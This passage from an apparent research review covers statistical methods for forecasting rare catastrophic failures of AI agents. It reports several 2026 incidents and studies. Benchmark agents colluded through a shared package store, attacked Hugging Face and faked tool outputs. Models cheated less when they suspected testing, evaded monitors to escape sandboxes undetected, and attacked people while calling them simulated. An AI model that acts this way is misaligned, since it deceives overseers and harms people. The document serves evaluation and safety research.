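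*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, calls this tendency to over-predict "safety-favorable". The current version argues instead that the error is not a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the tail and on the sizes of the two sets. The scatter of individual forecasts around the average is another reason not to rely on it. With 44 evaluation prompts and 891 in deployment, the bias makes up only about a tenth of the mean squared error on a straight tail. The typical error there is as large as the change in score between events that differ 25-fold in rarity, so many individual forecasts will be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias exactly, but most of the scatter remains.

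Curvature can make the forecast too high or too low. Suppose an evaluator draws a line through the scores that one episode in 100 and one in 1,000 exceed, and extends it to one in a million. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the forecast is 5.4 standard deviations above the mean, but the correct value is 4.8. If instead the logarithms of the scores follow a standard normal distribution, the forecast is 57 and the correct value is 116. On the line, one episode in a million exceeds 57, but the true rate is about one in 38,000. Both distributions have a limiting shape of zero, as the method assumes, but they are far from their limit at these thresholds.

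### A kind of task that the test missed

Noise and curvature cause errors within one continuous tail. A worse error occurs when the most dangerous episodes come from a kind of task missing from the evaluation set. Suppose that in one task in 10,000, someone has mistakenly pointed a clean-up script at the production database, and the agent nearly always runs the script. A random sample of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no such task, but a deployment of a million episodes would include about 100.

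Scores from ordinary tasks may not reveal the danger. Suppose one ordinary episode in 1,000 scores above 5 on a harm scale, and each further point makes a score ten times rarer. A line fitted to these scores predicts that one episode in a million will score above 8 and one in 32 million above 9.5. If the faulty script appears in one episode in 10,000, and every such episode scores above 9.5, the true rate at that level is about 3,000 times the forecast. The line still describes the ordinary tasks perfectly, so it would probably pass any goodness-of-fit test on the 1,000 scores.

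Replacing the line with a generalized Pareto curve doesn't solve this. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that such a curve can follow a bend in the tail but contains no information about a kind of input absent from the data. Recalibrating the forecast against earlier ones has the same weakness, because two evaluation sets can give identical forecasts when only one of the deployments contains the dangerous tasks. An evaluation set with one or two such tasks is also a problem, because the forecast changes sharply depending on whether they happened to be sampled.

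By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of including at least one such task. Extrapolation can reduce that number only when near misses on common tasks arise in the same way as disasters on rare ones. If an agent often comes close to deleting files it should have kept, those near misses probably help evaluators estimate the risk that it will delete an important one, but not what it would do if it found another company's password. The attacks that Anthropic found in its records in 2026 resemble the password case, because the harmful behaviour was common in a situation that its tests had not included.

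### Forecasts on real users' prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts were too low for all 11 models on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The elicitation probability was the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The models ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the error showed no trend with model size.

Schwarzer and Niekum plot one example for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its family. A line fitted to the top 50 of 250 evaluation prompts gave a forecast for another 2,050 prompts that was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). They chose this example to show a large error, so it isn't typical, but the consistent direction of the errors across 11 models is harder to dismiss.

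In contrast, Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst query were more often too high. This is probably because a single language model wrote all of their queries on each topic, whereas many different people wrote the WildChat prompts, which makes those prompts more likely to include rare kinds. But forecasts would also be too low if the tail curved upwards, and the direction of the error is not enough to tell which cause is responsible. Either way, the WildChat result is a reason not to rely on over-prediction for safety, at least when inputs are as varied as real ones.

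### Training a model to be forecastable

If common inputs provide little information about rare ones, a better forecasting method cannot help, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the small set, measure the error, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce it.

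Training a model to be more predictable can also make it more dangerous. If the forecast is too high, training can reduce the error by raising the worst deployment score to match it. In an early experiment without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of the failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment meant to raise an input's risk score.

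The first test was a password game. The model's instructions contain a secret password that it must never reveal, and users try to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, so the error itself fell by a factor of nearly eight. Training the model simply not to reveal passwords reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

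Both kinds of training also made the worst prompt's chance of success about 40 orders of magnitude smaller. At that level, the accuracy of the forecast hardly matters to a developer, and the difference in side effects matters more. After forecastability training, the models answered at least 14 of 16 ordinary questions normally, compared with at most nine after direct safety training.

The second test used the small grid world, where only about 0.15% of layouts had traps. Forecastability training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from ordinary training for higher rewards. When Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected each forecast using past errors, the factors rose to 52 for forecastability training and 26 for ordinary training. Forecastability training also made the agent slightly safer than ordinary training did, reducing the regret of its worst result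 by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6.

The results on the toxic WildChat prompts are more modest. The first attempts at both forecastability training and direct safety training ruined the model's replies. A gentler version, which limits how far the scores can move, kept the replies normal and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error shrank by a little less than half.

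Training against any measure can make it less trustworthy. The risk score in the password game depends only on the first word of the reply, so a model could lower it by revealing the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original version revealed the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first word, and the trained version never revealed it. Checking an agent this way would be much harder, because an agent can do damage in many more ways than a model with one password to protect.

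The method also needs examples of the rare inputs during training. In the password game and the grid world, the researchers built these inputs themselves, included them in the training data, and tested the result only on new inputs of the kinds used in training. The method could suit a developer who knows which situations are dangerous and needs repeated forecasts from small tests. The experiments give no evidence that it would make an agent predictable in a situation that nobody had thought to include.

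### The heatwave that was beyond the limit

The 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada exceeded the upper limit of a tail fitted to earlier years. It struck in late June, broke temperature records by several degrees and killed hundreds of people. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) fitted the extreme value distribution for maxima to the temperature of the hottest day of each year up to 2020, averaged over a region that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver. Their fit allowed for climate warming.

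The curve fitted those years very well. Its shape parameter was about −0.4, which put the highest possible temperature at 35.5 °C, give or take 1.3 °C. The previous record was 34.0 °C, so nothing in the data contradicted the limit. In 2021 the temperature reached 39.7 °C. Philip and colleagues then tried two other ways of fitting the curve.

| How the fit used the 2021 heatwave | How often such heat should recur there |
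|---|---|
| Not at all | Never |
| Only to exclude curves that make it impossible | Less than once in 10,000 years |
| As one more year of data | About once in 1,000 years, with a lower bound of 100 years |

They chose the last estimate but describe none of the three as fully satisfying. A single observation had changed the answer from "impossible" to "once in 1,000 years". An evaluator might fit a negative shape parameter to an agent's harm scores and find that the catastrophe level lies above the fitted upper limit. That evaluator is in the same position as a climatologist in 2020 and should not report a rate of zero.

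The heatwave could have been very bad luck, or it could have belonged to a different population from earlier ones, in which case the earlier years could not have predicted it. Philip and colleagues assume bad luck but leave the question open. They calculate that the world's land could hold about 60 heatwaves of this size side by side, so an event that happens once in 1,000 years in any one place would happen somewhere about every 15 years, and people notice the place where it happens. The same selection occurs when a company deploys an agent with thousands of customers and then studies the one whose database the agent deleted.

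Meteorologists disagree about how unusual the causes of the 2021 heatwave were. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) notes that earlier heatwaves in the region had similar causes, but that several of these causes were exceptionally strong in 2021. Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, write that the 2021 heatwave differed from known cases in that condensation over the Pacific had already heated the air days before it arrived. They also cite an argument that the 2021 temperatures therefore came from a different distribution.

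Their analysis suggests that part of the failure came from the statistical method. It used summer records from 438 American weather stations for 1950 to 2020. When each station was fitted separately, with greenhouse gases as the only changing influence, the 2021 temperature exceeded the estimated limit at more than 38% of stations. Adding drought, urban growth and the El Niño cycle reduced this to 28%. Pooling climate information across stations reduced it to 10.3%, and also accounting for heatwaves that strike many stations at once reduced it to 3.4%.

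Pooling data this way might also help with agents, if an evaluator fits related tasks together instead of one at a time. However, Zhang and colleagues built their model after the heatwave, so they knew what it had to explain, even though they left the 2021 temperatures out of the fit. Without the measure of urban growth, the 3.4% would have been 9.4%. A forecaster in 2020 would have had no obvious reason to prefer the version that turned out best.

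The possibility that the whole curve is wrong can matter more than the estimate itself. Ahn and colleagues make a similar point about confidence levels. If a method has a 5% chance of failing, and a cautious analyst treats catastrophe as certain whenever it fails, the overall risk is at least 5%, however small the estimated rate. They recommend reducing the chance of failure to about the size of the rate being estimated, which takes surprisingly few extra samples. That works for random error but not for a curve of the wrong kind. Suppose a fitted tail gives one catastrophe per million episodes, but the evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that an undiscovered weakness in the agent makes the true rate one in 1,000. The expected rate is then about 11 per million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the possible weakness.

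## Do agent episodes meet the assumptions these methods need?

Extreme value methods rest on assumptions that hold for rivers but may not hold for AI agents. An evaluator who extends a curve from ordinary harm scores to a catastrophe assumes that rising scores lead towards the catastrophe, that episodes fail independently, that the scores are accurate, and that the agent behaves the same way in use as in tests. Unlike a river, an agent may violate this last assumption by acting differently when it suspects a test.

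### Near misses on the road

Road engineers have long used near misses to estimate the risk of crashes. Songchitruksa explains in *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation* that crash counts are not a good guide to the safety of a single junction, because crashes are too rare and random and police report them too inconsistently. In 2006, Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko published a method that instead applies extreme value theory to events that happen more often.

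A common measure is post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. Two cars on crossing paths may miss each other by three seconds or by half a second, and a time of zero is a collision. The analyst reverses the sign so that higher values are worse, fits a tail distribution to the closest encounters, and estimates the chance of reaching zero.

Engineers can also check their estimates against recorded crashes. *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, a report from Purdue University, found a significant relationship between the number of close encounters and the number of recorded crashes. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* compared block maxima with peaks-over-threshold on 4,189 lane changes, and *A cross comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* compared how well several models estimated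 crash frequencies at four intersections in British Columbia. *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory* studied head-on collisions during overtaking. It fitted a curve to the shortest times to collision with the oncoming vehicle, which required no crash records.

Even on roads, the scale may not cover every crash. Most near misses involve drivers who braked or steered in time, but a sleeping driver does neither. Near misses among alert drivers may therefore be poor evidence about crashes in which the driver was asleep.

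### What would count as an agent's near miss?

An equivalent measure for agents would have to rise gradually with the danger and reach a known value when the catastrophe occurs. It would also have to pass through the values just below that one before most real catastrophes. Ordinary harm scores often fail this last condition. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear a temporary folder, and the agent runs a delete command that takes the folder's name from a variable. The variable is empty, so the command wipes the whole disk. The 40 steps before the command were routine, and a judge would have given the episode the lowest harm score until the command ran.

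The total catastrophe rate is then g + s, where g is the rate of catastrophes that develop through near misses and s is the rate of sudden ones. A fitted tail estimates only g, so the evaluator still needs the rule of three to bound s. In the earlier worked example, the fitted estimate with a shape of zero was 1.2 catastrophes per 10,000 episodes, but sudden ones could add as many as 15 per 10,000, so even a perfect fit would hardly improve on counting.

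Evaluators could design better measures, such as how few safeguards remained between the agent and the damage. A deletion stopped only by a missing password would then score higher than one stopped by three separate controls. But this measure takes only a few whole-number values, which makes it hard to fit a curve. Evaluators could instead use a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to a destructive command when it chose a different one. This would reveal some sudden failures before they happen, much as the elicitation probability of Jones and colleagues does for queries. It would not reveal the empty-variable failure, because the model expected that command to be harmless.

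A developer can test whether a score gives any warning of serious failures by taking failures that have already happened, cutting each transcript just before the harmful step, and mixing them with transcripts of harmless episodes. Judges then score them all without knowing which is which. If the failures score no higher than the rest, extending a curve through those scores is pointless. The developer can also pick a milder event that does occur, such as any deletion the user did not request, fit the tail to scores below the level of that event, and compare the forecast number of events with the actual count.

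Both checks need known failures. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the evaluation organisation METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. A log used to estimate rates should also include near misses and the number of episodes searched.

### One failure or 700

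Counts and fitted tails usually assume that each episode is an independent draw. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not fit that assumption. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened, based on about 1,300 transcripts and a record of the agents' messages.

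An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents looking for ways to cheat found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used the store as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it.

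These were 700 failures by the count of episodes, but only one incident. The difference changes the arithmetic of rare events. Consider a failure rate of one in a million per episode and a deployment of a million episodes:

| How failures arrive | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | 95% upper bound on the rate after a million clean episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 63% | 3 per million |
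| 10 at a time | 1 | 9.5% | 30 per million |
| 700 at a time | 1 | 0.14% | 2,100 per million |

If failures come 700 at a time, an average of one failure per million episodes means one outbreak per 700 million episodes. A deployment of a million episodes then has about a one-in-700 chance of containing an outbreak. But the failures in an outbreak arrive together and may overwhelm backups and staff that could have handled a single failure. Clustering also means that a million clean episodes rule out much less for evaluators (last column), because a failure rate of 0.2% per episode could still produce no outbreak in the test.

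Extreme value theory has a standard measure of clustering, the extremal index θ (theta). If scores depend on one another but their distribution stays the same over time, the chance that none of n scores exceeds a high level x is about F(x)^(nθ), where F(x) is the chance that a single score doesn't exceed x. For independent scores, θ is 1 and the chance is F(x)^n. If high scores cluster, θ is lower, and 1/θ is the average number of high scores in a cluster. If failures come 700 at a time, θ is 1/700, so a million episodes give as much information about the worst case as about 1,430 independent ones.

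Analysts estimate θ by dividing the number of clusters by the number of exceedances. If 100 of 2,000 scores pass the threshold and they form 25 clusters, θ is 0.25. Analysts usually correct for clustering by keeping only the highest score from each cluster and fitting the curve to those 25 values, which is called declustering. This doubles the standard error of a shape parameter near zero, from about 0.1 to 0.2.

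Hydrologists can usually recognise a cluster by its dates, since high water on three consecutive days is probably one flood. Agent episodes may instead be linked by a shared memory, a faulty update or, as in July, a package store that nobody had intended as a means of communication. An evaluator has to know about the link to group the episodes correctly.

The extremal index θ also depends on how many agents run at once. Suppose each failing agent causes R others to fail on average. If R is below 1, a cluster contains an average of 1/(1−R) failures, which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the cluster can keep growing until it runs out of agents or someone stops it. A value of θ measured on 100 agents would then be far too high for a deployment of 100,000.

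Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, similarly explain the July attack as a rare deviation that spreads faster than agents recover from it. They tested agents in four set-ups on 20 tasks. The agents caused harm 0% to 5% of the time when they started normally, and 40% to 95% of the time when they took over a task that had already gone wrong. The experimenters directly inserted unsafe beginnings written by a modified model, so the result does not show how often one agent would corrupt another in real use. It does show that R can be high even when agents working alone rarely fail.

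The same paper describes a simple test of whether runs are isolated. The experimenters started two containers with the default settings of a widely available coding agent and tried to send a file from one to the other over the network. The transfer succeeded, but it failed when they switched off the receiver's network. Evaluators could run such a test before every large evaluation. Isolating the runs makes test failures closer to independent, but the forecast then applies only to a deployment with equally good isolation. For connected agents, reporting the rate of incidents separately from their sizes would be more informative.

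Scoring each episode separately can also miss the warning signs of an outbreak. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and that agents had gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June. A judge who sees only one episode might treat a message to an unknown agent as a minor breach, even though comparing episodes would show that the isolation had failed.

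### Agents that notice the test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring AI systems possible are weakening. In one of the tests behind it, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (also reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, 2026). Earlier UK AISI tests had found that every model examined could reliably distinguish evaluation scenarios from deployment data when asked to.

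A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act differently as a result. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 provides stronger evidence that test awareness affects behavior. cheema reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

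*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on the size of the effect. Adding one line to the instructions to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

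No curve fitted to test scores can correct for such a change. An agent might take a dangerous action once in 1,000 episodes when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation episodes and in no real ones, its rate is one in 25,000 in the evaluation and one in 1,000 in use. A second agent might have a rate of one in 25,000 in both. The two agents could produce the same distribution of test scores, so any forecast based only on those scores would be the same for both, although the first would take dangerous actions 25 times as often in use. Running more test episodes would give a more precise estimate of the first agent's rate in the evaluation, but not of its rate in use.

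An evaluator could analyse only the episodes in which the agent showed no suspicion of being tested. With 2,000 episodes and a 96% rate of suspicion, that leaves 80. If none of the 80 contains a dangerous action, the upper bound on the rate of such actions is 3.75%. The agent may also suspect a test without writing it down, and the tasks that raised no suspicion may be unusual.

Discarding episodes in which the model suspects a simulation would also discard real failures. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence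 even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

Tests can make agents look worse as well as better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. This may be compatible with peralice's result, because the line about a benchmark of agent behaviour also hints at what the benchmark measures.

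The best available way to address this problem is to measure the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use by comparing matched decisions, as OpenAI has started to do. Replaying real work, as Williams and colleagues do, should also make a test harder to recognise. A comparison works for behaviour common enough to count in both settings. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the evaluator has to assume that the gap is similar to that for milder misconduct, and there is little evidence for this. An old measurement also may not apply to a new model. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose from near zero almost to the level of American models in a few months.

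### New tools, new users and attackers

An agent's deployment can also change while its behaviour stays the same. A new tool can raise the greatest harm an episode can cause. If a negative shape parameter reflects the limits of an agent's permissions, the fitted upper limit no longer applies once the agent can make payments. Anthropic notes that the internet access in the UK AISI exercise with Mythos 5 was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is. Results from before and after that change come from different systems, even if the model is the same. It is sensible to evaluate an agent again whenever its tools or permissions change.

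A change of users is easier to handle if the evaluator knows the failure rate for each type of task. Suppose an agent fails once in a million ordinary tasks and once in 10,000 tasks that involve administering a server. If server tasks make up 1% of use, the overall rate is about two per million. If a new group of customers raises that share to 10%, the rate becomes about 11 per million. The developer can calculate the new rate without new tests by using the reweighting that Yu and colleagues suggest. Reweighting can't help with types of task missing from the evaluation, whether by chance or because nobody used the agent for them at the time.

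Attackers are a harder problem because they choose their inputs. A prompt that appears once in a million randomly sampled episodes adds little to the average risk, but an attacker who finds it can send it 10,000 times in an afternoon. The risk then depends on how likely the worst prompt is to work and how much effort it takes to find. Forecasts of worst-query risk estimate the first, and success rates after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts help estimate the second. Both apply only to the attack methods the evaluator tried, and attackers will adapt to any defence the developer adds. It seems better to report the risk from attackers separately than to include it in a rate per episode.

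Real use may also begin before the official test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. If a company's own staff run agents on its computers for months before release, the forecast should count those episodes as part of deployment. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees so they can test models at that stage.

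### Errors at the top of the scale

A judge that is almost always right can still badly distort the estimated rate of a rare event. Suppose the true rate of catastrophes is one in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless episode in 1,000. In 100,000 episodes, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and, on average, at most one real catastrophe, so the measured rate will be about 100 times too high.

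In principle, the evaluator can subtract the false alarms. If the judge catches a share s of real catastrophes and wrongly flags a share f of harmless episodes, the measured rate is sp + f(1−p), which can be solved for the true rate p. But the number of false alarms varies by about 10 from one set of 100,000 episodes to the next, which is too much to detect a single real event. The evaluator would also need to know f to within about one in 100,000, which would take around ten million harmless episodes with reliable labels.

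Graded scores have the same weakness, and it gets worse higher up the scale. Suppose the share of true scores above x is e^(−x), and the judge mistakenly gives a 10 to one episode in 1,000. Errors then make up about 2% of the scores above 3 but about 75% of those above 8, because true scores that high are rare. A curve fitted to the scores above 8 would mostly reflect the judge's mistakes, even though the judge is right 99.9% of the time.

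Misses are as damaging as false alarms, and they are probably more common in the episodes that matter. *Monitoring is a depreciating asset*, a blog post, cites a test in which three leading models overlooked dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of harmless activity. In another UK AISI experiment, reported by 凤凰网科技, models were asked to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the properties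 monitors rely on are weakening faster than the team had expected.

An agent may also falsify the record the judge reads. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts from the July attack. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". The fakes they found were small, obvious experiments, but the researchers could not rule out more convincing ones. A log kept outside the agent's environment would be harder to alter.

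People can remove most false alarms by reading the high-scoring episodes, about 100 out of 100,000 in the first example, but they can also dismiss real failures. When peralice first skimmed the episodes that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the flags looked like grader errors. A closer reading showed that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers used in its solutions.

An evaluator can measure how often the judge misses dangerous episodes by planting known ones among the others, since reading flagged episodes doesn't reveal the misses. If the judge catches all of 60 planted cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the share it misses, provided real failures are no harder to spot than the planted ones. Some planted cases should therefore be long, and some should include an agent's false explanation of its actions.

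The engineers at Purdue had a similar measurement problem. They tried two automatic systems for extracting vehicle movements from video, found neither accurate enough, and went through the recordings frame by frame. An agent evaluator with 100 exceedances could also review them by hand if the transcripts were short. But many transcripts from the July attack ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing and made errors they did not catch for some time.

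## Can rare actions be made common enough to count?

An evaluator can avoid extrapolating to a dangerous action by making it happen often, counting it, and correcting the count for whatever made it common. The Siren tests of sandbox escapes make the action common but don't correct the count. The correction is simple arithmetic when the evaluator knows how much more likely each run has become.

### Importance sampling

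Importance sampling means drawing runs from a distribution in which the rare event is common and then giving each run a weight. Let P(x) be the probability that the agent under test produces run x, and let Q(x) be the probability that a second model, the proposal, produces it. If the evaluator draws N runs from the proposal, the estimated probability of the dangerous action is

(1/N) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

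where h is 1 if the run contains the action and 0 otherwise. A dangerous run that the proposal produces 1,000 times as often as the agent therefore counts as a thousandth of an event. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every dangerous run that the agent can.

Suppose an agent destroys a database in one run in 10,000 and the proposal does so in one run in five. Each run of the proposal that destroys a database gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 runs of the proposal, the evaluator will see about 100 such runs, and 100 × 0.0005/500 gives the correct rate of 0.0001, with a standard error of about 9% of that rate. Direct sampling would take about 1.25 million runs to reach the same precision. With only 500 direct runs, there is a 95% chance of seeing no destroyed database.

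That is the best case, because every dangerous run has the same weight. Now suppose the agent has two ways to destroy the database: it deletes it in 2 runs per 100,000 and overwrites it in 8. Under the proposal, the agent deletes it in 20% of runs but overwrites it in only one in 10,000. In about 95% of tests with 500 runs, the evaluator sees no overwriting and gets an estimate of 2 per 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. In most of the others, a single overwriting with a weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to about 160 per 100,000, which is 16 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but almost no single test comes close to the true rate. The evaluator can't tell this from the weights, because in most tests all the dangerous runs have equal weights, which looks ideal.

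### The first tests on small models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested estimation methods on a problem where the true rates could be measured. The task was to estimate how often a small model, given random text of a certain kind, would predict one particular next token. The text might be random hexadecimal digits, or "He screamed:" followed by capital letters. Wu and Hilton measured the true rates by running models with one, two and four layers on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and chose target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

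Two of their methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that made the target token likely. Two others, called activation extrapolation, fitted a distribution to the model's internal numbers or output scores on ordinary inputs and extended it to the rare event, much as a fitted tail extends ordinary harm scores. Both kinds did better than direct sampling, and importance sampling generally did better than extrapolation.

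Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if its search never finds an input that triggers the event. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes how a deceptive AI system might behave well on every input that testers can find, so they would not detect its small chance of mistaking a real situation for a test, or the reverse. The centre would like to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the model's internal structure instead. For example, if a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active together, and each was active on 1% of inputs, the estimate would be 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, even if no one had seen the event. This assumes that the features are independent. If they always switched on together, the rate would be 1%. The centre acknowledges that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

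### One request, thousands of answers

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* studies full answers instead of single tokens. It measures how often a model's random choice of words leads to a harmful answer to a fixed request. Five small open models each answered each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests, but over 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

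The researchers avoided needing 10,000 attempts per request by using variants of each model that were more prone to the behaviour. A variant too different from the original would produce very uneven weights, so they blended the two or let the variant write only the beginning of an answer. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

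The evidence is weaker at that end of the range. Each reference value came from 10,000 directly sampled answers. If a request's true rate of harmful answers is one in 10,000, there is about a 37% chance that none of the sampled answers is harmful, and the comparison left out requests where that happened. The remaining reference values would then average 1.6 in 10,000, so even a perfect estimator's results would look somewhat too low.

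The estimates also depended heavily on wording. The researchers had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the target model. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Nobody can check the first figure by direct sampling, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will encounter.

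For this reason, the paper also forecasts the worst of a set of unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. The researchers estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases, and the estimate predicted the other 70% well. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request in the larger group also had a paraphrase in the smaller one. They were therefore forecasting new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting new kinds of request.

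Importance sampling and tail fitting can work together. In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had to use the probability of one fixed sentence in place of each query's true elicitation probability. Measuring a probability of one in 1,000 to within about 30% takes some 11,000 direct samples per query. Importance sampling would cut this to between 550 and 1,100 if it reduced the number of samples 10- to 20-fold. It improves the scores that go into the forecast, but it is still an assumption that the fitted line continues beyond them.

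### Failures concentrated on a few inputs

The proposal can also be a different mix of inputs to the same model. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* to measure very low error rates, with 99.999% accuracy as the eventual goal. Measuring an error rate of one in 100,000 by direct sampling, with a standard error of one in a million, takes about 10 million questions.

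Researchers built sets of about 100,000 arithmetic problems by changing the names and numbers in a template, and found that errors clustered. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by the model gpt-oss-20b came from problems in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The procedure starts with random problems and, in each later round, samples more heavily from the values that appeared in failures. After several rounds, it uses importance sampling to estimate the error rate for the original mix of problems. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. It also distinguished between models whose ordinary scores look identical. On one template, two models with over 99.9% accuracy had error rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

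These were arithmetic errors, but agent tasks have similar parameters, such as which tools are available or whether a folder name is missing. If an agent wipes a disk only when a variable is empty, a search of this kind could learn to produce empty variables. But the search needs some failures to learn from, because a round without any leaves the mix of inputs unchanged. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template that had too few failures to measure. They also kept some of the original distribution in every proposal to limit the weights. If 10% of the samples come from the original, no weight can exceed 10. This limit prevents the worst outliers but would hardly help in the database example, where the weight that ruins the estimate is only 0.8.

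### Training a model to produce the event

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further and train the proposal. Training increases a signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, such as the probability of a command that any dangerous sequence would have to include, so the method doesn't need examples of the event. A penalty keeps the proposal close to the original model so that the importance weights stay manageable.

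They tested it on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, mostly on whether a particular token appears in a short text, for which they could calculate accurate reference rates down to one in a billion. For token events with rates below one in ten million, direct sampling took on average more than 800 times as much computing as the method, even with training included. Once the proposal was ready, 128 samples usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 15.

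For more common events, the training takes more computation than it saves. The table shows events in which GPT-2 Small produces three given words in order within ten tokens. The sample counts are the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value.

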